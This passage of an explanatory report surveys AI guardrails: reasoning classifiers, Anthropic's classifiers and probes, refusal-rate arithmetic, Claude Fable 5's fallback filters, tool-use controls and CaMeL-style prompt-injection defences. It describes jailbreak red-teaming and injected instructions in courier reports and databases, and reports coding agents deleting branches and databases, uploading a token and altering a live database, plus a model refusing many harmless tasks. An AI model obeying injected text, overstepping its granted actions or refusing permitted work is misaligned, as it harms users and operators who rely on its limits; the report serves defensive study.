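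Islam and colleagues suggest that the training method is partly responsible. Developers often give a larger model both the prompt and its correct label, then ask for a justification. A guardrail trained on such justifications learns to produce one-sided arguments. Their model, ARBITER, writes the most plausible harmless interpretation of a prompt and the most plausible harmful one, compares them, then labels the prompt. For the message about the neighbour's parcel, the harmless interpretation might be that the customer suspects two deliveries were mixed up, and the harmful one might be that the customer wants a stranger's address.

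ARBITER also uses a different training loss. Ordinary training averages the error over every token, so a one-token label after 300 tokens of reasoning would account for about 0.3% of the total. ARBITER's training averages the error within each part of the output, such as the reasoning and the label, and then adds those averages using chosen weights. In its developers' tests on three benchmarks, ARBITER outperformed the guardrails they compared it with.

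Written reasoning can help staff review a decision, but a convincing explanation may not reflect what caused the decision. ARBITER therefore also lists the words in the prompt that support an unsafe label. Staff can test the list by removing those words and checking whether the decision changes.

Other designs write an explanation only when someone needs one. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B has a fast mode that gives only a label and an optional mode that also writes out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which learns from ARBITER but does its intermediate reasoning in latent tokens, which are internal states not turned into words. A separate adapter can reconstruct a written explanation on demand. This would suit the retailer, whose staff will read very few of a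 million daily decisions, but a reconstructed explanation also needs testing against the decision it describes.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. These are especially dangerous because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon.

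Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests based on the constitution, along with harmful and harmless replies. They translated and rephrased these examples, added known kinds of jailbreak, and had a language model invent further attacks. They also included a large pool of harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

The January 2025 system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The input classifier judged the request. The output classifier estimated, after every token, whether the complete reply would turn out to be harmful:

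L = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

BCE is the loss described above, y is the label for the whole reply, and p_t is the estimate after token t. L_next is the ordinary next-token prediction error, which helps keep training stable, and λ sets its weight. If p_t exceeded the threshold, the system stopped the reply. During training, the team gradually replaced each token's estimate with the highest estimate so far. This matches live use, where the system cannot resume a reply it has stopped.

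Anthropic tested an early prototype through human red-teaming, inviting 405 people to try to defeat its safeguards and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). No submission answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it there.

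The improved version used smaller classifiers, more harmless categories and recalibrated thresholds. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation for running the model. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%.

The low refusal rate and the human red-teaming therefore come from different systems. The improved version covered only chemical weapons, and the team tested it with automated attacks. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also acknowledges that a bug-bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak. For the retailer, an extra 0.38 points would mean about 3,800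 wrongly refused customers a day, nearly four times the number of forbidden requests.

### Judging the exchange as a whole

A reply such as "Yes, it went to number 14" looks harmless by itself but becomes a disclosure when it answers a question about the neighbour's parcel. Therefore, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the reply in the context of that request. In red-teaming, this roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but it needed 50% more computation than the previous system.

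The team reduced the cost with a cascade. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The average cost per exchange is:

C = c₁ + e · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the first and second stages, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. In the team's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so reducing its compute would save the most.

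The final system screens with a simple linear probe that reuses activations the main model has already computed. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-weight classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. Because screening adds almost no compute and the system escalates 5.5% of traffic, total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

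One high score on a single token should not stop a reply, so the system smooths the probe's scores as the reply grows:

m_t = a · s_t + (1 − a) · m_(t−1)

The new average m_t combines the latest score, s_t, with the previous average. Suppose a is 0.5, the average starts at zero and the threshold is 6.5. A single score of 8 raises the average only to 4, after which it falls. Three scores of 8 in a row raise it to 4, then 6, then 7, which crosses the threshold.

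Training the probe is difficult because the label applies to the whole exchange, including its harmless opening. The team gives each position in the text a weight:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on high scores. With τ at 1, a position scoring 4 gets about 400 times the weight of one scoring −2. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with little penalty, but training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

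When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it. The system then combines the scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why the probe and a classifier together stopped more of the recorded attacks than either did alone. The second stage is also useful because the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

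From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the final system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper compares it with the earlier designs:

| System | Added computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
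| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and ensemble | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system saves a lot of computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than either intermediate design.

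The red-teaming results are encouraging but rest on few discovered vulnerabilities. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious vulnerability, an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, that many attempts would reveal 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but would still have about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. No participant found a universal jailbreak, although experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

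### Google's probes and long inputs

OpenAI added activation-based classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, and Google has deployed probes with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues developed Google's probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only inputs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Long documents were the main difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request has little effect on the average for a long document. If 10 tokens score 8 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.91, which looks harmless. Using the highest single score would solve that problem, but a longer document is also more likely to contain an accidental high score.

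The team's chosen probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table shows its results on very long inputs, with those of two alternatives:

| Probe | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average in a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

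The team trained the chosen probe only on short inputs. Training on long ones gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The probe's design mattered much more than the random seed, but the team still trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

Google's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's scores. It accepts requests with very low scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. At one setting, it did better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

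If the retailer's weekly training raised every probe score, more harmless requests would cross the upper threshold in Google's cascade, which would flag them without consulting the second model. Anthropic's cascade would send them to the second classifier, whose score could still prevent a refusal, though the raised probe score would also count towards the final result. If training lowered the scores instead, both cascades would let more forbidden requests through at the first stage, and the more accurate second model would never examine them.

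## How accurate are these guardrails, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Suppose the retailer's filter catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. Each day it catches 950 of the 1,000 forbidden requests, but it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct, so a customer who gets a refusal has probably done nothing wrong.

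### The arithmetic of rare requests

This share, the filter's precision, depends on how common forbidden requests are as well as on the filter:

precision = r · p / [r · p + f · (1 − p)]

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of requests that are forbidden, which is 0.001 for the retailer. On a test set where half the prompts were forbidden, the same filter would have a precision of 99.5% and an F1 score of 97%. Its F1 score in live traffic would be 27%. For half of the live flags to be correct at the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.095% of legitimate requests.

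A cascade can get close to that. Suppose the first stage uses little compute and has 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It passes 990 forbidden and 49,950 legitimate requests to a second stage, 5.1% of all traffic. If the second stage catches 96% of those forbidden requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones, the cascade catches about 950 and wrongly flags 999, so nearly half of its flags are correct.

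This calculation assumes that the second stage's error rates hold for the requests that reach it. The first stage has already flagged those requests as suspicious, so they are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 2%, it would flag 4,995 legitimate requests, as many as the single filter does. The retailer therefore has to test the second stage on requests that the first stage has flagged.

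The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a conversation. If each of ten harmless messages has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the conversation has a 4.9% chance of at least one.

### Accuracy and delay in recent tests

A filter that has to finish before the customer sees a reply must be fast as well as accurate. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs on the inputs and outputs of its customer-facing agents. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, reads a description of the agent's purpose and outputs a single token, meaning allow or block. About 93% of its input is the same every time, so the server can reuse most of the computation.

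On one accelerator, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 checks a second, and 90% of checks took no more than about 61 milliseconds. At 30 checks a second, the slowest 1% began to take more than 100 milliseconds. These figures exclude network time. The retailer averages about 12 requests a second, or 23 checks if it screens both inputs and outputs, so one accelerator could handle the average load but might slow down during busy hours.

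Uber's team gave up some security for speed and fewer false alarms. In the team's comparison, the model it chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests but let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A similar model let through 7%, but its median delay was 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the chosen model. The fastest model, with three billion weights, approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

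In production, Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit before they reach the model. The false-block rate presumably excludes these rejections, since they alone exceed 1%. At that rate, the retailer would turn away about 21,000 requests a day for being too long.

Guardrails that write out their reasoning are much slower. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many models on nine public safety benchmarks, processing eight inputs at a time. The F1 scores below are averages over three tasks: judging requests, judging replies and recognising refusals.

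| Model | How it decides | Average F1 | Delay per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | Writes its reasoning, then a label | 83.95% | 792 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Gives a label, then an optional explanation | 78.55% | 38 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose mode | Gives a label only | 84.50% | 64 ms |
| REALGUARD-8B | Reasons in latent states, then gives a label | 84.91% | 57 ms |
| REALGUARD-1B | Reasons in latent states, then gives a label | 82.88% | 27 ms |

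A retailer that ran GuardReasoner before and after its main model would add about 1.6 seconds to each reply, with no gain in accuracy over the best fast models. LR-Guard, the other latent-reasoning design, shows a similar speedup. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-Guard processed inputs one at a time 19.4 times as fast as the written-reasoning model it learned from, and 10.9 times as fast in batches of 50.

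A cascade can reduce the use of expensive hardware without saving time. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested one in which a simple classifier on an ordinary processor checked requests before a 322-million-weight model on a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator. The simple classifier settled 123 of 130 test requests but took about 39 milliseconds for each. The cascade averaged 42 milliseconds, compared with 22 for the larger model alone.

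### Harmless questions with alarming words

Guardrails often refuse harmless questions because they share vocabulary with harmful ones. Chen tested for this with Chinese questions about law and regulation, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime. Before training on such questions, the 322-million-parameter model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless ones (36%), and a larger model of a different design flagged 215 (90%). Training reduced the smaller model's false flags from 85 to one.

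One error in 238 is a rate of 0.42%, but with so few questions the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. At 2.3%, the retailer would wrongly flag about 23,000 requests a day. The result does show that examples from the operator's own subject can remove most false alarms of this kind. The retailer's examples might include "someone stole my parcel" and "how do I kill the account?"

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

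People disagree about the right answer for some test prompts. The customer who asked about order 4471 and the neighbour's address, for example, made a legitimate request and a forbidden one in the same message. Uber's test set contains 180 such mixed messages, and the filter blocked 92.2% of them. Based on the same filter decisions, the false-positive rate is 3.6% if mixed messages should be blocked, but 17.1% if they should be let through so that the agent can help with the legitimate part.

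Scores also depend on the policy a test assumes, as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes showed, and an operator's own rules can differ even more from a benchmark's. When Pal and colleagues gave their filter only a list of prohibited behaviour, it caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a flight. When they gave it a refined list of permitted tasks instead, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of those out-of-scope requests.

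A filter's average score can hide poor performance in one language, as a retrained model's can, and anyone who discovers the gap can switch to that language. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built their filter on an English embedding model and did not test it on attacks in other languages, so its recall of 95.9% applies only to the kinds of prompt they tested.

Accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar traffic. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, LR-Guard had an F1 of 83.7% when its training data came from the same collection, but only 69.3% or 70.4% when the data came from either of two other collections. Specialising can make this worse. After Chen trained the smaller model on legal questions, its accuracy on a broader Chinese safety test fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Mixing general examples back into the training data raised accuracy to between 64% and 65%, much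 as replay preserves refusals in the main model.

Finally, a benchmark's prompts stay the same while users adapt. Ahmed and colleagues found that their default threshold of 0.25 caught every prompt disguised in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. But they had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to catch DrAttack prompts, which hide the pieces of a harmful request in an innocent-looking template. Lowering it for everyone would flag more legitimate requests. If each rewording of a prompt independently had a 95% chance of being caught, an attacker who tried 14 rewordings would have a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

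### Claude Fable 5's cautious filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block harmless requests. According to Anthropic's launch post, the filters were classifiers that looked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

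Anthropic said its classifiers triggered, on average, in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over very different users. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, while someone drafting contracts might never see this fallback.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a cybersecurity classifier with a "safety margin", meaning that it is designed to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. Someone who narrowly bypasses it therefore usually gets help only with a request in that margin. Before launch, outside testers in a bug-bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

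Under one safeguard, Fable 5 still answered requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic made its help less effective, initially without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card, the technical document published with the model. The listed methods include changing the prompt and adding steering vectors, which are numbers that alter the model's internal activations. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

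Researchers objected strongly. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a leading laboratory worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Hidden weakening, unlike an open fallback, also means that a researcher whose training code fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the guardrail had weakened the model's help.

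Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

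The cybersecurity filter became stricter in July. On 12 June, the US government had imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards and have Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

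Anthropic itself said that this added little direct protection. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Programmers doing routine work would see more false alarms, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's policy to describe harmless uses in more detail. Fable 5 could now answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and give clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5.

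If the new boundary is right, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. But Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, only an assurance that it still "generally" triggers on them. The 85% drop in fallbacks could come from better accuracy, greater permissiveness, or both, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the recall of the old and new classifiers.

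### What independent testers could measure

The fallbacks made it harder to measure what Fable 5 could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how four organisations dealt with them:

| Tester | Treatment of flagged tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | First place, with about 8% of tasks falling back |
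| Vals AI, on graduate-level science questions | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 93.18%, second place |
| Vals AI, on the same questions | Counted refusals as failures | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Agents' Last Exam | Reported them separately | 22.8% passed when Fable 5 worked alone, 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Declined to run its verified tests | No score |

Vals AI's overall index hardly changed when refusals counted as failures, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer choosing a model by that index would have missed the problem with science questions. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic to help it detect misuse. ARC Prize objected because it did not want to expose its private test questions. Anthropic promised not to train on this data.

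Some model switches were also easy to overlook. Claude Code recorded them in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### Who benefited and who paid

Anthropic argues that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Launching with strict filters let programmers, analysts and many others use it sooner. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 could still use the model available before the launch, which is better than a refusal.

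On the science questions, Opus 4.8's answers raised Vals AI's score by almost 38 points, which suggests that this fallback was often good enough for exam-style problems. It may have hurt performance more on longer tasks. The pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was about five points lower when Opus 4.8 took over, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

The objection is that the guardrails burdened some people for the benefit of others. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, yet researchers and clinicians in those fields got the least from its new model. Clinicians waited about two months for the improvement, including the suspension, and professional biologists were still waiting after it arrived. Neither group had a say in where Anthropic set the limits.

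Whether broad filters justify their burden on legitimate users depends largely on how much a malicious user could have gained from Fable 5. Anthropic's assessments found that its biological abilities could provide significant help unavailable elsewhere. If that is right, two months of unnecessary fallbacks is a small burden by comparison. The case for broad filters is weaker when other models can already do what the filter blocks, as with the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The hidden safeguard is harder to defend than the filters in either case, because users could not respond to a restriction they did not know about.

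### Appeals and vetted access

A user who disagrees with a block can report it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that these reports help the company narrow its filters, but describes no review that would reverse an individual decision. The user can accept the other model's answer or edit the message and try again. Editing helps attackers as well as honest users whose wording caused a false alarm.

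Charging for blocked requests discourages repeated attempts, but people whom the filter wrongly blocks also have to pay. At launch, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) said developers would not pay for input that a classifier blocked before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for these blocks in biology, distillation and frontier-model development. It said the charges were meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories.

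Vetted access bases part of the decision to allow a request on who sends it. A question about a virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory but alarming from an anonymous account, and a classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish the two. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a Cyber Verification Program for people with a legitimate defensive purpose and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. The company also considers "account trust signals" when refining its safeguards.

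Verifying users can reduce false alarms without loosening the filter for everyone, but applicants have to prove who they are and wait for approval. Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal, and a programme for organisations may exclude independent researchers. Availability varies by model, since Opus 5.5 was not part of the cybersecurity programme when Anthropic published that page.

The retailer could use a simpler version. A customer who manages an elderly parent's orders has a good reason to ask for the parent's delivery details. Once the parent has authorised this, the order system can grant access to that one account, so the decision no longer depends on how the request is worded. For other disputed refusals, the retailer could offer a human agent. If a fifth of the 4,995 wrongly flagged customers accepted and each conversation took five minutes, staff would spend about 83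 hours a day on these conversations.

### Telling users which model answered

Anthropic's own apps notify the user of each switch and label the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the fallback model unless the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so the trigger may be something the user never typed.

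Developers who use the API must set up a fallback on every request, or a flagged request returns a refusal. Bricken and colleagues also warn that a switch to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may not be visibly marked. After one fallback, later messages may go straight to Opus 4.8 without a new marker, and a streamed reply may begin with Opus 4.8's text if the block came before any output. The reliable evidence of a switch is the usage record, which lists each model that handled the request.

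If the retailer built its assistant on a model with such fallbacks, its customers would see only what the retailer chose to show them. The retailer should therefore log the model that answered as well as the one it requested. Otherwise staff might blame the weekly adapter for a poor reply that another model wrote, or train on that reply in the next round as if it were the assistant's own.

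## What limits the actions of a model that can use tools?

Suppose the retailer lets its assistant issue refunds, change delivery addresses and send emails. Filters that judge text will miss many of the resulting mistakes, because each step can look ordinary. For example, an assistant that looks up one customer's order and emails it to another has disclosed private data, even though both steps are routine. Whether the command "refund order 4471" is right depends on what happened to the parcel, which the command doesn't show.

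A model that can use tools can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the company's coding agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

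### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text in a model's input to make the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which the user types, from indirect injection, which an attacker places in a web page, email or document that the model reads during a task. The retailer's assistant might encounter indirect injection in a courier's report or an attached file.

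Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that models are vulnerable to prompt injection because software joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single stream of tokens. No known method reliably makes a model obey the trusted instructions and ignore any instructions in the untrusted text.

Filters that look for injected instructions can also remove text the agent needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In one comparison, adding a detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from about 61% to 32%. Willison's more basic objection is that even detecting 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

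### Limits on refunds

Permissions and ordinary code outside the model give firmer protection, because they apply whatever the model writes. Weekly retraining can weaken a refusal, but it can't raise a refund cap. The retailer might use these controls, with the firmest first:

| Control | Rule for the assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and short-lived credentials | The refund tool opens only the logged-in customer's orders, with a key that expires after 15 minutes | A false claim about the customer's own order |
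| Allowed destinations | Money returns only to the card that paid | A refund the customer is not owed |
| Isolated execution | Code that opens attachments cannot reach the network or the order database | Misleading text in the attachment |
| Spending and rate limits | $50 a refund, $100 an account each month, $25,000 an hour in total | Many small false refunds |
| Reversible actions | Each payment waits a day, so staff can cancel it | A fault nobody notices in time |
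| Confirmation by a person | Staff approve refunds above $50 | Approval out of habit |
| Action classifier | A model compares each refund with the order and the returns policy | Missed and wrongly blocked refunds |

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Under the first two rules, an injected instruction to pay a stranger fails because the refund tool cannot make that payment.

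A spending limit caps the loss from a fault but doesn't prevent the fault. If the assistant normally issues 10,000 refunds a day averaging $30, it pays out about $12,500 an hour. An hourly limit of $25,000 leaves room for busy periods but would soon stop a retrained version that approved every claim. A limit on each account stops a customer from splitting a $400 claim into ten claims of $40. If 5% of refunds need approval, staff would review 500 a day, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each.

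Some of these controls have gaps that the refund example doesn't show. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it leak private data in a plausible message. The retailer could reduce this risk by allowing emails only to the address on the customer's account. According to Anthropic, isolation also requires configuring each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

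Reversibility matters because agents can act faster than people can intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. A backup that the agent couldn't access would have let staff restore the data.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

An attacker can still use an injected instruction to misuse the actions that these limits permit. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from adding actions to a plan. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text but cannot call tools.

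Suppose an employee asks the assistant to refund whichever item the courier reported as damaged in order 4471. Before any software opens the report, the privileged model writes a short program:

1. Fetch the courier's report.
2. Ask the quarantined model which item was damaged.
3. Look up that item's price in the order.
4. Refund that amount.

An interpreter runs the program and passes each result to the next step without showing it to the privileged model. If the report contains an instruction to refund every order placed that week, the interpreter does not carry it out, because no step in the program does that. Researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

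The report can still cause a wrong answer, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains in a formal analysis of such designs. If the quarantined model names a television instead of a mug, step 4 will refund the television.

CaMeL therefore attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policy. The retailer could require approval for any refund whose amount depends on outside text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how such tags combine. If a value z comes from x and y, only people who may read both can read z:

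readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the customer and staff may read the order, and the courier and staff may read the report. Only staff may read a summary of both, so the interpreter would stop the assistant from emailing the summary to the customer without approval.

Tags that track only the data can miss information that an action reveals. If a program sends an email only when a private note mentions fraud, the recipient learns something about the note even though the email doesn't quote it.

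This kind of design also assumes that the user is honest. The retailer's users are mostly customers, who may lie about a parcel. CaMeL would not detect the lie, so the retailer would still need its refund limits.

### The cost in completed tasks

In an independent rerun on AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system the paper introduces, completed 59, with slightly weaker security. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's code, which may have affected the result.

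Most failures in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues came from committing to a plan too early. After reading in a courier's report that a neighbour has the parcel, an ordinary agent can decide to contact the neighbour, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran each agent with and without CaMeL:

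| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

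CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models the least, but those models also had the least room to improve in security. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points on the benchmark and became no more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on whether anyone has already tried a particular attack.

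### What later designs changed

The same experiments exposed a weakness in systems with several agents. One agent may treat a database entry as untrusted data but then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. In one demonstration, an injected instruction reached the second agent this way and made it email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent was running CaMeL.

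The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Average attack success across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The team calls the added overhead modest, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell from 73.2% to 66.0% and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%. The interpreter can lose track of some data that depends on an untrusted condition, so the software doesn't yet fully enforce the guarantee.

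*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model has to plan for screens it has never seen, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still could not add actions, but misleading content on the screen could make the program take the wrong branch.

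*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time and lets the planning model read untrusted text when necessary. Once it has, a person must approve any consequential action.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should count these approvals as well as completed tasks, because many agents without such protection already ask before every consequential action. Their system, Prudentia, can ask a person to approve a piece of data instead of an action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than each job. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. However, a user who mistakenly approves a malicious email may authorise everything in it.

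### Approval fatigue

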